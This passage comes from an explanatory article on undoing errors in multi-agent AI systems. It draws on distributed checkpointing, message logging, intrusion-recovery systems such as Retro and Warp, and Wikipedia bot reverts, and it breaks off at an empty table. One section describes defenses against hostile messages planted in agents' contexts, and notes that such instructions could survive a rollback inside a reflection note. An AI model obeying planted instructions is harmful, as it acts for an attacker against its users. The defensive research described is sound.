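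Some checkpoints can never be part of a consistent set, whatever the other agents save later. A's hour 2 checkpoint is one, because it needs a matching checkpoint that B saved after sending its hour 1 message and before receiving the hour 3 message. B saved nothing between those hours, and it can't go back and do so.

Netzer and Xu found the general rule in 1995, and Elnozahy and colleagues describe it. It uses chains of messages called zigzag paths, in which each agent along the way sends the next message after receiving the previous one, or before receiving it but with no checkpoint of its own in between. An agent's checkpoint is useless exactly when a zigzag path starts with a message the agent sent after the checkpoint and ends with one it received before the checkpoint. A's hour 2 checkpoint is useless because A sent B a message at hour 3 and received one from B at hour 1. B sent its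 message before receiving A's, but the two still form a zigzag path because B took no checkpoint between hours 0 and 4.

By the same rule, B's hour 4 checkpoint and A's hour 6 checkpoint are useless. B's hour 8 checkpoint isn't, because a checkpoint saved by A soon after hour 7 would have matched it, but A failed before saving one.

### Saving checkpoints together

The simplest remedy is for all the agents to save at the same time. A coordinator asks everyone to stop, deal with any messages still on their way and save a provisional checkpoint. Once everyone has confirmed, the coordinator makes the checkpoints permanent and work resumes. With AI agents, the whole group would have to wait for the last model to finish its current step.

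Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to record a consistent state of a group of processes without stopping them. In their example of what goes wrong without coordination, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If the software records the first process while it holds the token, and records the connection between them after that process has sent the token, the combined record contains two tokens. If the token were the right to publish a web page, restoring that record would let two agents publish it at once.

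Their method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the work itself:

1. Any participant can start by saving its own state. It then sends a marker to everyone it can message, before it sends anything else.
2. A participant that receives its first marker saves its state immediately and sends out markers of its own.
3. A participant that has already saved adds to the record any messages that arrive from another participant before that participant's marker. These were on their way when the snapshot began.

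The method assumes that messages arrive in order and none are lost. If A starts snapshots at hours 2 and 6, its marker reaches B before its next message each time, so B saves just after A does. When A fails at hour 9, both return to about hour 6 and each loses about three hours of work.

The recorded state may never have existed. Suppose A saves, sends its marker and then sends B a question. Before the marker arrives, B sends A a progress note. B saves when the marker arrives. The combined record shows that B has sent its note and A has not yet sent its question, although A sent the question first. Chandy and Lamport proved that this does no harm. Neither message depended on the other, so they could have been sent in the opposite order, and the recorded state could have occurred between the start and end of the snapshot.

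A checkpoint doesn't have to involve every agent. The survey describes a version in which the agent that starts a checkpoint involves only the agents it has exchanged messages with since the last one, then the agents they have exchanged messages with, and so on. An agent that has exchanged no messages since the last checkpoint can keep working.

### Saving when a message arrives

Agents can also choose when to save, as long as they take extra checkpoints when incoming messages require them. In one scheme, every agent numbers its checkpoints and attaches its latest number to each message it sends. If an agent receives a message with a higher number than its own, it saves before reading the message and gives the new checkpoint that number. All checkpoints with the same number then form a consistent set.

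In the example, A's hour 2 checkpoint is number 1. The hour 3 message carries that number, and B, still at 0, has to save a checkpoint before reading it. Messages force A to save in the same way at hour 5, and B again at hour 7. A's hour 6 checkpoint and B's forced checkpoint at hour 7 are both number 3, so the two agents roll back to those, and A loses three hours and B loses two.

The agents saved three extra checkpoints for the four they had planned. In practice, the ratio of forced to planned checkpoints can be much higher. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, a study using a working prototype and simulations found at least twice as many forced checkpoints as planned ones in every experiment, and the method scaled poorly with the number of processes. Agents that exchange messages constantly would presumably trigger even more.

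### Logging messages and replaying them

Strom and Yemini described a third approach in 1985. It assumes that a program will always do the same thing if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order. If a log contains every unpredictable event, such as each message received, a failed program can restart from its latest checkpoint, replay the logged events and return to its state before the failure.

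In the example, A returns to hour 6, repeats its last three hours of work and sends the hour 7 message again, word for word. B recognizes the duplicate and ignores it, so B loses no work.

| Method | A returns to | B returns to | Hours of work lost or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checkpoints | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Joint checkpoints at hours 2 and 6 | 6 | just after 6 | about 6 |
| Forced checkpoints | 6 | 7 | 5 |
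| Logging and replay | 6, then repeats its work | stays at 9 | 3 |

The log has to be complete. If A acts on an event, tells B the result and crashes before the event reaches permanent storage, A can't repeat what it did. B's state then depends on something nobody can reproduce, which makes B an orphan, and it has to roll back. Pessimistic logging avoids orphans by writing each event to storage before anyone else can see its effects. Optimistic logging writes later, which is faster when nothing fails. Elnozahy and colleagues report that every commercial message-logging system they knew of used pessimistic logging, because recovery is simpler.

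They favoured joint checkpoints for most other purposes, since coordinating had come to add little overhead compared with writing to storage. But few commercial systems had adopted any of these methods by 2002. The survey suggests this was perhaps mainly because recovery was hard to implement.

### Before anything leaves the system

None of these methods can undo an external effect such as a sent email. Before a system sends anything out, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem.

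Suppose that halfway through hour 8, B wants to email a customer a quote based on A's hour 7 message. A has to save first, even though B has its own hour 8 checkpoint, because A sent that message after A's last checkpoint. If B sends the email before A saves and A then fails, both agents go back to the start, and the customer holds a quote that neither has any record of. With joint checkpoints, the whole group has to save before each email, which makes sending slow. With pessimistic logging, B can send the email immediately, because everything it depends on is already in storage.

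The system should also save inputs, such as what a customer says on a phone call, before an agent acts on them. The customer may not repeat the call.

People in a shared workspace are also part of the outside world, since nobody can roll a colleague back to hour 6. Applied strictly, the rule would require agents to make their state recoverable before a person sees any of their edits. This would protect against lost state, but not against mistakes like the wrong quote.

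### When the messages are files

AI agents communicate through shared notes and files as well as chat messages. If Agent A writes a price into a sheet and Agent B reads it, A has in effect sent B a message. The count of messages sent and received therefore has to include writes and reads of shared files, or the test will accept sets of checkpoints that don't match.

One way to do this is to treat the workspace as a participant with its own checkpoints. A write is a message to the workspace and a read is a message from it. The theory then explains what goes wrong when someone restores the files but not the agents. Suppose Agent B creates a file of discount rules, and the team restores the folder to a time before the file existed. B's context still describes the file, so B may write code that loads it. In the terms of the test, B has received something the restored workspace never sent.

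If B has already told Agent C where the discount rules are, C's context contains the same false statement, even though C never opened the folder. Restoring the files and B's context would correct B but not C.

### Returning one agent's context and files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's context and files in step. For the moment before each model output, the system has a record of the context and a matching copy of the workspace folder. A stuck agent can ask for a list of these earlier points, choose one and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system then starts a new process, restores the files and context to that point and adds the note. It reads everything before that point from the log instead of running it again, so an email the agent sent before then doesn't go out twice.

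They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks that they adapted from existing benchmarks. After each attempt, a checker told the agent the first requirement it had not met. With GPT-5.4, agents that simply kept going completed 62.2% of the tasks, agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts completed 78.0%, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. The researchers then switched off one part of the system at a time:

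| What goes back | Note from the failed attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Files and context | yes | 87.8% |
| Files only | yes | 65.9% |
| Files and context | no | 51.2% |
| Context only | yes | 43.9% |
| Nothing | no | 62.2% |

Restoring only the files, which leaves the discarded work in the agent's context, was barely better than not rolling back. Restoring only the context was much worse than not rolling back, probably because the agent resumed work among changes it had no record of. These results are for one model, but they fit the theory well.

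A strictly consistent state would keep nothing from the abandoned attempt, so it would exclude the note, which carries information from that attempt. But without the note, the agent did worse than if it had never gone back. In one task, an agent repairing an astronomy library ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the test files it had to preserve. After the rewind, it had its repairs and the original files, and it knew from the note which setting had caused the damage.

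A note can also carry false statements across the rollback. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, point out that AgentRewind doesn't explicitly check which retained information is still valid. Their own system, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), can keep lessons about how the environment behaves, but it treats anything the agent observed as a result of an undone action as history that needs checking again. In the price sheet example, the agent could keep "the supplier's website lists 110" after a rollback, but not "the sheet shows 110". On three benchmarks, RIR raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods it was compared with.

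### Returning several agents

AgentRewind rolls back one agent in one workspace, and RIR also follows a single line of work. Neither rolls back a second agent that has read the first one's messages, so their results don't show whether the approach works for a group. In a shared folder, AgentRewind could also erase other people's work, as Copilot CLI's old whole-workspace rewind could. In Agent C's case, AgentRewind can't undo the chat message about the discount rules, because the message is an effect outside the workspace.

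A system of several agents could use the same numbering scheme. The software that passes on chat messages and file reads would attach a checkpoint number to each, and an agent would save a checkpoint before reading anything with a higher number than its own. Like any record of what agents read, this would miss anything they read without going through that software.

Agents could also go back more often than necessary if they announce every rollback. Suppose A fails and announces it, B goes back and announces that too, and C has read messages from both. If B's announcement reaches C first, C goes back once for B and then further back for A. Elnozahy and colleagues show that the number of rollbacks can double with each agent in a chain, so the fifth agent can go back eight times for a single failure. Agents can avoid this by announcing only the original failure, not the rollbacks it causes.

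### A model that doesn't repeat itself

Replay assumes that a program does the same thing every time, but language models often don't. Zhuang and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and method three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. In 25.3% of the 656 combinations, at least one run succeeded and at least one failed. Some of this variation came from the tools and timing, not the models. But two runs that both succeed can still differ at every step, so the figure is a poor measure of how often an agent repeats itself exactly.

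Mraz and colleagues suggest logging model outputs, which avoids this problem after a crash. Classical systems already log the answers to requests such as the time of day, so that a replay uses the recorded answer instead of asking again and getting a different one. If the software logs each output before another agent can read it, no agent becomes an orphan. This is pessimistic logging, and the delay it adds should matter less for agents, since writing a few paragraphs to disk takes far less time than generating them.

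The classical methods, like database theory, are designed for crashes, but an agent that makes a mistake keeps working and can pass the mistake on to others. Suppose A misreads a supplier's email halfway through hour 6 and sends B a wrong price at hour 7. A's replay has to stop just before the mistake, and A then sends B a different message. B has already acted on the old one, so it has to either go back to hour 7 or receive the correction and adjust. If the log contains both agents' outputs, A loses two and a half hours of work and B loses two, and neither has to go back further.

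Choosing the right checkpoint is also harder after a mistake. Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that a consistent snapshot can contain a document that has failed a check or a plan based on outdated assumptions. In their example, an agent saves an approved draft and later saves an experimental edit that fails its check. Restoring the latest checkpoint brings back the rejected edit. The agent might then repair the edit and finish the task, and anyone who looked only at the result would not notice that it had restored the wrong checkpoint.

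Joint checkpoints make this worse if the system keeps only the latest set, as is usual. If A misread the email at hour 1 and told B the wrong price at hour 3, and nobody noticed until hour 9, the set from hour 6 would contain the error in both agents, and the set from hour 2 would contain it in A. The team would have to return to the start, which it could do only if it had kept a copy of that state.

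## Can a bad actor's changes be removed while everyone else's are replayed?

A computer break-in raises the same problem as a wrong price that nobody notices for days. Other people keep working, and some of their work gets mixed with the intruder's.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes an attacker, Eve, who breaks into a Linux server. She creates an account for herself and adds a line to a shared typesetting script, so that anyone who runs the script restarts her malicious program. Meanwhile, an administrator creates an account for Alice, who logs in and typesets a paper. Restoring the previous night's backup would remove Eve's changes, but also Alice's account and paper.

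Cleaning up by hand is slow. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich report in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* that manual recovery took five days after intruders broke into SourceForge, a site that hosts software projects. Researchers have therefore tried to build software that works out what the computer would contain if the attack had never happened but everyone else's actions had.

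### Malicious transactions and undoable mail

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002) give algorithms for repairing a database after an attacker's transaction has committed. Rules against reading uncommitted data no longer help at that point. Legitimate transactions may depend on the attacker's data directly or through other transactions, so the algorithms find those transactions too and restore only the damaged part of the database. With the simplest versions, nobody can use the database during the repair, while later ones let new transactions run at the same time. Luenam and Liu built a version for a commercial database, described in *ODAM*.

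Attackers can exploit this kind of repair. Yu, Zang and Liu point out in *Defensive Execution of Transactional Processes against Attacks* that it also rolls back legitimate transactions, and that rerunning them can slow the system enough to make it vulnerable to denial of service. For example, an attacker who changes one exchange rate used by every invoice could force a company to redo all its invoices.

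Brown and Patterson rewound everything in their e-mail store and replayed the users' requests, which avoids having to find the damaged part. Their software logs each request before it reaches the mail system, so the log records what the user wanted, such as delivering a message or moving it to a folder. The system adds little overhead, and one disk can hold days or weeks of the log.

Replay can restore only work that arrived as a mail request. If a colleague edited a configuration file on the server during that time, the rewind removes the edit, and replay can't restore it because the edit isn't in the log. Kim and colleagues also object that the method can't handle an intruder who bypasses the mail software, for instance by guessing the administrator's password and logging in directly.

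### Tainting

Goel, Po and colleagues (2005), in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, log the requests that every program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. An administrator gives Taser something suspicious, for example a strange file, and Taser searches the log backwards for possible sources. Once the administrator has chosen the real source, Taser searches forwards and marks as tainted everything the attack may have influenced:

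- A program that reads a tainted file becomes tainted.
- A file that a tainted program writes becomes tainted.
- A program that a tainted program starts becomes tainted.

Taser leaves untainted files alone. It rebuilds the contents of each tainted file by starting from an old snapshot copy and replaying the legitimate writes made before the file was tainted.

On a shared computer, taint spreads widely. Eve's new account adds a line to the password file, which taints the file. Every login program reads that file, so Alice's login is tainted too, and so are her text editor and the paper she writes with it. Taser would remove the paper, although Eve never touched it.

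Goel and colleagues therefore offer looser policies that ignore some kinds of contact, at the risk of missing part of the attack. Kim and colleagues compared the policies on the six scenarios that had served to evaluate Taser, and added their own system, Retro:

| Method | Correct repairs | Removed legitimate work | Missed part of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taser, counting all contact | 0 | 6 | 0 |
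| Taser, ignoring signals and messages between programs | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Taser, also ignoring file names and attributes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Taser, also ignoring file contents | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Retro | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An administrator would have to know which policy suits each attack, and in two of the six scenarios no policy worked. Retro's developers made the comparison and had an interest in the result, but Goel and colleagues describe the same trade-off themselves.

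### Rerunning only what changed

Retro, which dates from 2010, also keeps a detailed log and regular snapshots, but it reruns affected actions instead of removing them. Once an administrator has identified the bad action, the repair works like this:

1. Retro replaces the bad action with a harmless one, such as a write of zero bytes.
2. It returns the files that the action changed to an earlier snapshot and reapplies everyone else's writes to them.
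3. It goes through the later actions that read those files, in order, and checks whether each would now read the same data as before.
4. If the data is the same, Retro keeps the action's old result.
5. If the data differs, Retro reruns the action on the repaired data and then checks whatever read the new result.

Suppose Retro removes Eve's line from the password file. The command that created Alice's account had read the file with Eve's line in it, so Retro reruns it, and the repaired file contains Alice's line but not Eve's. Alice's login had also read the file, but it used only her own line. Retro reruns the small function that looks up that line and gets the same answer, so it doesn't rerun the rest of the login. The password file therefore gives Retro no reason to check what Alice did afterwards, and her paper survives.

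Tainting marks everything the mistake could have influenced, whereas re-execution tests whether it made a difference. Suppose an action f read input i and produced f(i), and the repaired input is i′. Tainting discards f(i) whenever i came from a tainted source. Retro keeps f(i) if i′ = i. If the inputs differ, it computes f(i′), and if that equals f(i), everything that relied on the result can stay.

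Re-execution also produces a correct result where tainting can only discard the affected work. In one scenario, an attacker changes some database records, and a legitimate user then runs a script that updates other records. Retro restores the database and reruns the script, so the database keeps the user's updates without the attacker's changes.

### The quote in the price sheet

Suppose Agent A wrongly changes the lamp's price from 100 to 120. The shop insures only items that cost more than 500, so Agent C reads the price and marks the parcel "no insurance". Agent D then reads that mark and writes the packing instructions. The software records reads and writes for each cell.

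| Later change | What it read | Tainting | Selective re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person corrects the product name | Product name | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Agent B writes a quote of 240 | Unit price | Removes it | Reruns it and gets 200 |
| Agent C marks the parcel "no insurance" | Unit price | Removes it | Reruns it, gets the same mark and keeps it |
| Agent D writes the packing instructions | Agent C's mark | Removes them | Keeps them without a rerun |
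| Agent B emails the quote | Quote | Can't recall it | Can't recall it, but shows that the amount has changed |

The quote is wrong, so it gets recalculated. Agent C's mark also depended on the wrong price, but 100 and 120 are both well below 500, so the effect of the mistake ends there and Agent D's work is unaffected. A longer chain of work after Agent C would widen the difference between the two methods.

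### How Retro performed

Kim and colleagues measured how much the comparison in step 3 saves. They staged four attacks, two of them recorded on a decoy server that accepted any password, while legitimate users kept working. They then repaired each attack with and without the comparison:

| Attack | Processes repaired with the comparison | Without it | User decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the administrator's password | 1 | 430 | 1 |
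| Deleting traces from the system's logs | 59 | 60 | 0 |
| Eve's attack | 58 | 513 | 1 |
| Replacing the remote login program | 530 | 530 | 3 |

The comparison avoids almost all reruns when an attacker changes one line of a file that everyone reads, but none when the attacker replaces a program that everyone runs, because every login then has to happen again. Retro can't rerun a login from somebody's own computer, so the administrator had to redo each session by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system. An agent that spoils a template used for every document in a company would cause the same difficulty.

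Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks it was tested on, including the six from the Taser paper. According to the Retro paper's summary, six of the ten needed no user input, but its detailed results show that the user had to make a decision in five. Most of these decisions were simple, such as confirming that a login session belonged to the attacker.

Linux gives each new account the next free number. Undoing Eve's attack removed her account, so rerunning the command that created Alice's account would have given Alice a different number. Retro would then have had to rerun everything Alice did. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues made the rerun try the original number first and pick a new one only if that fails.

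### Decisions that software can't make

Some conflicts remain because a person acted on data that the repair has removed or changed. Suppose that, before the team finds the wrong price, a customer haggles over the quote of 240 and a salesperson types "5% off agreed" beside it. After the repair the quote is 200, already below the agreed price of 228. Keeping the note would lower the price further, to 190, while deleting it would erase the record of a real agreement. The salesperson can probably settle this quickly, but a rerun can't determine what they would have agreed to at 200.

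Retro can at least tell people that they saw something false. It records everything displayed in a user's terminal, and if a repair changes what the user would have seen, it emails them the difference. In one of Taser's scenarios, an attacker deletes a user's files and the user notices they are missing. After the repair, the user gets an email showing the file listing with the files in it. An agent could receive the same kind of message in its context.

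When network traffic changes, Retro lets the administrator ignore the change, send the new version and wait for a reply, or resolve the matter by hand. Sending again is safe for a request that only looks something up, but not for Agent B's email.

### When the bad change carries an innocent person's name

In web applications, an attacker can also make changes under another user's name. *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a system that addresses this problem. Suppose Eve hides a small program in a wiki page. When Alice opens the page, her browser runs the program, which edits another page using Alice's login. The wiki's history lists that edit under Alice's name, so removing all of Eve's edits would leave it in place, while removing all of Alice's would also delete her own work.

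Warp records users' input in the browser as well as the server's actions, so it can distinguish what a user typed from what an attacker's program did. It also keeps old versions of the database's contents, so it can roll back parts of the database and replay the legitimate actions that followed.

An administrator can use Warp without finding the attack. When a security fix for the wiki comes out, Warp applies it as though the wiki had always had it. On the fixed wiki, Eve's hidden program would never have run, so Warp removes its edit and replays Alice's typing. *R3*, by Li, Kraft and colleagues, later pursued a similar idea, letting developers run changed code on past events. Warp's approach suits mistakes that come from a faulty rule. If an agent's instructions contained the wrong discount, someone could correct the instructions and rerun every task that used them.

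The price of all this is constant logging:

| System | Test application | Slowdown | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro | A site for submitting conference papers | 35%, or almost none with a spare processor core | 4 GB a day |
| Warp | MediaWiki | 24–27% lower throughput | 2–3.2 GB a day |
| Aire | Askbot, a question-and-answer site | 19–30% more processor time | 6–9 KB per request |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. On much heavier workloads, such as compiling the Linux kernel repeatedly, Retro's runtime overhead rose to 89–127% and its logs to 100–150 GB a day. At 4 GB a day, a 2 TB disk lets an administrator go back about a year. Chandra's *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* reports that repair takes a fraction of the original running time when the attack affected few requests.

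### Who may ask another service to repair itself?

*Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) presents Aire, a system that extends replay to separate services that send each other requests. Aire recovered from four realistic attacks, including one modelled on a flaw in Facebook's use of OAuth. OAuth lets one service act for a user in another through an access token instead of a password, so an attacker who steals a token can make changes in a service they never broke into.

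Aire lets the repair spread gradually because no single administrator controls all the services, and some may be offline when the repair starts. Meanwhile, the services disagree. If an intruder used a shop's token to order 500 lamps from a supplier, the shop's records could be repaired while the supplier's system still lists the order, and any agent that reads both will find a contradiction.

The supplier also needs evidence that a repair request is legitimate. Otherwise, anyone could cancel an inconvenient order by claiming that an intruder placed it. The supplier could let each party cancel only the requests it sent, but the shop's token wouldn't be enough to prove who is asking. The intruder used that token to place the order, and whoever holds it could also cancel genuine orders. The shop should have to prove its identity in some other way. Even then, the supplier may reasonably refuse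 if the lamps have already left the warehouse.

People can also need a repair in a system they can't access. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a customer shouldn't need access to an employee's agent console to correct a record. It proposes giving each agent action an identifier that affected people can use to dispute it. If Agent B's email included such an identifier, the customer could question the quote directly, and the shop could trace it to the wrong price.

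### Finding one request's changes on a busy server

Later systems have concentrated on working out which changes belong to which request. A web server may handle hundreds of requests at once, and its files and database don't record which request caused a given change. *Sanare* uses deep learning to match web requests to the database statements and file operations they caused, so developers don't have to modify the application. *Ancora* (2025) isolates the operating-system calls that a single malicious request triggered and uses them to find the affected files and database rows. In *Ultraverse*, Ko, Xiao and colleagues (2022) address the next step, updating the database as if a past operation had been different or had never happened. They also suggest using this to remove someone's personal data when privacy law requires it.

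A company whose agents all share one service account has much the same attribution problem, but it can easily avoid it by giving each agent its own account. This doesn't work with an intruder, who won't keep to an assigned account.

### Does this work for AI agents?

Some of the hardest parts of intrusion recovery are easier with agents. Retro relies on someone else to find the intrusion and assumes the intruder hasn't tampered with its logs. An agent's tool calls are usually on record, so listing its direct actions may take one search. But a script the agent started can change files that don't appear in any tool call, and only an operating-system log would record those changes.

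Choosing what to remove is harder with an agent than with an attacker like Eve. An administrator wants to keep none of Eve's actions, so it is enough to find her first connection and remove everything that followed from it. An agent that has done one harmful thing has often done many useful things too. Removing only the harmful action changes what the agent would have had in its context afterwards, so a strict repair would rerun all its later steps.

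Rerunning a model costs money, unlike rerunning an ordinary program. If each of the 430 processes in Retro's password example were an agent task costing 50 cents, rerunning them all would cost $215, while rerunning only the one that Retro repaired would cost 50 cents. Avoiding unnecessary reruns therefore saves more with agents.

It is also less reliable with agents. Retro can stop when a rerun gives the same output, but a language model may word the same conclusion differently each time. Suppose a mistake affects one task, whose output feeds three others, each of which feeds three more, for a total of 40 tasks over four levels. Also suppose that correcting the mistake changes none of the conclusions. If a rerun produces different wording 10% of the time, the expected number of reruns is 1 + 3(0.1) + 9(0.1)² + 27(0.1)³, or about 1.4. If the wording differs 90% of the time, the expected number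 is about 31 of the 40.

Agents can avoid some of this by passing on short, fixed values. Agent C's "no insurance" is easier to compare than a paragraph explaining why the lamp needs no insurance. The repair can also treat the old answer as Retro treats Alice's account number, and ask the model whether the answer still holds before asking for a new one. This saves money, but the model may be too likely to confirm its old answer, which risks keeping a mistake.

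### Selective re-execution in agent systems

Several systems from 2026 avoid rerunning steps by checking whether their inputs have changed. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) records each step's output and everything it depended on. In its example, an agent retrieves sources, analyses them and writes a summary. If only the instructions for the summary change, the system keeps the retrieval and analysis. If a source changes, it redoes the analysis and summary. *Inherit-MAS* (2026) reuses a recorded result unchanged only if the complete request and its context match the recorded ones.

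*REVISE* (2026) handles corrections that users make while an agent is working. Earlier methods go back to the first conflict and discard everything after it, including any unaffected work. REVISE stops the steps that the correction has made invalid, keeps those it can prove are still valid, and recomputes the rest. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a system in which agents debate a decision, rechecks only the items that refer to a changed item. It treats a partial repair as safe only if the repair covers everything that must be redone. Otherwise, the agents debate the whole decision again.

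All of these can rerun only the steps that the software launched itself, so they can't redo a person's work in the same sheet.

Repairs can also go wrong when the record of dependencies is incomplete. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) tested repairs on workflows with successive changes, using dependencies extracted from the agent's observations. In its example, an agent picks a supplier because of a delivery estimate. When the estimate changes, the approval and spending decisions based on that choice may be out of date. The results did not support always using this kind of repair instead of recomputing everything. Full recomputation takes more work, but it can't miss a dependency.

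*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, points to an older database method that tolerates uncertainty better. It deletes everything that might be affected, then restores whatever still has support. For example, it would delete a quote and then restore it because a signed contract also supported it. This works in databases because the rules that derive one fact from another are known. The survey suggests that agent systems could combine declared dependencies with observed reads, and recheck more work when the dependencies are uncertain.

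Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded included any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required.

### When an agent receives a hostile message

Some agent research deals with attackers, who may plant false messages, memories or tool results. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) combines tainting with re-execution. When a check rejects an agent's program, the system taints the program, the messages that contributed to it and anything recorded as derived from them. If it can't identify the message responsible, it taints every untrusted message the agent could see. The agent then tries again with a context built only from approved material, such as verified claims and structured data about the rejection.

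Broad tainting does less harm here than in Taser, because the system discards only what the agent was reading and then has the agent write the program again. If an agent writes itself a note before a rollback but after receiving a hostile message, the note could carry the attacker's instructions into the new attempt. The strict list also addresses this risk.

*PropGuard* (2026) also discards a compromised response and has the agent produce a clean one. If the attacker corrupted a tool's output and the task needs that tool, PropGuard marks the tool to be called again. This is harmless for a web search. But according to *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, rerunning a tool that places orders requires either an interface that can be reset or a compensating action.

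## What happens when bots' edits are reverted in bulk, or when bots revert each other?

Retro and Warp need special logs to work out who changed what. Wikipedia has kept a public record since 2001 of each page's successive versions and the account that saved each one, and people and bots edit the same pages. A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits through its own account, usually by fixed rules, to do jobs such as repairing links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2016) cites an estimate that bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014. Most of these bots are far simpler than AI agents, but volunteers have spent two decades removing their mistakes from pages that other people were still editing.

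### Rollback and undo

MediaWiki, Wikipedia's software, gives editors two main ways to remove an edit, rollback and undo. According to Wikipedia's rollback guideline, rollback reverts the latest edit to a page, and any edits directly before it by the same editor, with one click. Rollback takes effect immediately, while undo first shows the user what will change, according to Wikipedia's help page. Undo can also remove an older edit, using a three-way merge to keep the later ones.

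Suppose a bot wrongly changes a town's population from 25,000 to 52,000.

| What happens next | Rollback | Undo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores 25,000 | Restores 25,000 |
| The bot adds a correct postcode | Restores 25,000 but removes the postcode | Restores 25,000 and keeps the postcode |
| A person fixes a typo in another section | Can't reach the bot's edit | Restores 25,000 and keeps the typo fix |
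| A person rewrites the population sentence | Can't reach the bot's edit | Reports a conflict, so someone has to edit by hand |

Once a person has edited the page, the rollback link appears beside that person's edit instead of the bot's. An agent told to "roll back this page" could easily click that link, removing the person's typo fix and leaving the bot's wrong population figure. But if someone saves a new version after the user loads the page and before the user clicks the link, the rollback fails with an error message, which protects the new edit.

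Rollback can't remove a page that only the bot has edited, because there is no earlier version to return to. An administrator has to delete it.

### Undoing a whole batch

When a faulty bot has edited thousands of pages, people can use a mass-rollback script to revert many of the edits at once. The bot's contributions page lists all its edits, with a rollback link beside each one that is still the latest on its page, and the script clicks all those links. If a bot has spoiled 1,000 pages and people have since edited 80 of them, the script repairs the other 920. This preserves people's later edits, but the bot's errors stay on those 80 pages until someone undoes them individually. Those are probably among the busier pages, where more readers will see the errors.

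Wikidata, a database of facts that the Wikipedias share, has a tool called EditGroups that groups all the edits from one upload into a batch, which a user can undo with a single request. According to EditGroups' *Reverting batches*, the tool detects which edits people have already undone and tries to revert only the rest. It also counts the undone edits in each batch, since a high number suggests that the whole batch is faulty. The revert continues on the server after the user closes the browser.

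Undoing a batch of edits creates a new batch that tries to revert each original edit, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the bug tracker for Wikipedia's software. Each revert is attempted separately, so a later edit that blocks one need not block the others, though the batch can end up partly reverted. People can inspect the new batch like any other, which makes this safer than a restore that leaves no record.

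EditGroups has weaknesses that would worry a company relying on it. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *The EditGroups tool needs new maintainer(s)*, the tool's maintainer reports struggling to maintain it and says that undoing faulty bot imports would take much longer without it. The login permission it uses can expire partway through a large revert, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Bot authors are also reluctant to label their edits as batches because EditGroups isn't an official part of Wikidata, and the community is unlikely to require them to. Without those labels, someone has to find the faulty edits another way.

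### Two faulty uploads

In *I need to reverse all Wikibase uploads/QIDs*, a user of OpenRefine, a program for cleaning and uploading data, describes uploads that the program reported as failed but that had gone through. The data was uploaded several times, and each upload created new Wikidata items with new identifiers. The user noticed the duplicates, other editors were upset, and the user had to ask for the removal of six batches because only administrators can delete items on Wikidata. If anyone had linked another item to a duplicate in the meantime, deleting the duplicate would also have broken that link.

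As with a compensation that runs twice, an identifier for each new record would have let Wikidata recognize the repeats.

The second case was harder to undo because much of the batch was correct. *Download reversions?* concerns about 2,400 list entries that Rachel_Helps had matched to Wikidata items. About 1,300 of the matches came from OpenRefine, and at least several hundred of those were wrong, including some that linked to the wrong person. Other users noticed and reverted some of the wrong matches by hand. Undoing the whole batch would also have removed the correct matches, including many of the 711 that came from a different tool.

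The reverts had corrected Wikidata, but the file on Rachel_Helps's computer still contained the wrong matches, and uploading it again would have restored them. Rachel_Helps therefore asked for a list of the reverted items to correct the file, and another user suggested exporting the list from the batch's EditGroups page. An agent whose context still contains a wrong price also needs a list of what was reverted.

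### Do bots fight each other?

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. They counted a revert whenever an edit returned an article to the exact text of an earlier version. Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times.

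These averages partly reflect how much bots edit. On English Wikipedia, about 0.2% of bots' edits were reverts of other bots, while 7.9% of people's edits were reverts of other people. Tsvetkova and colleagues put more weight on how the reverts went back and forth. In 46% of English bot pairs with any reverts between them, each bot had reverted the other, compared with 9% of pairs of people. The typical gap between reverts was about a month, and some exchanges lasted for years. They concluded that even bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

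In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) collected a new set of bot reverts, using the same definition, and investigated what the bots had been doing. The press had described one exchange, between Xqbot and DarknessBot, as a fight. An old title for the article on relations between Japan and the United States redirected readers to the current one. When a person renamed the article, the redirect pointed to a page that was itself a redirect, so Xqbot corrected it. Seven months later, another person restored the article's previous name, and DarknessBot corrected the redirect again. This restored the redirect's earlier text exactly, so it counted as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. Both bots were running the same code, and both edits were correct.

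| | Tsvetkova and colleagues | Geiger and Halfaker |
|---|---|---|
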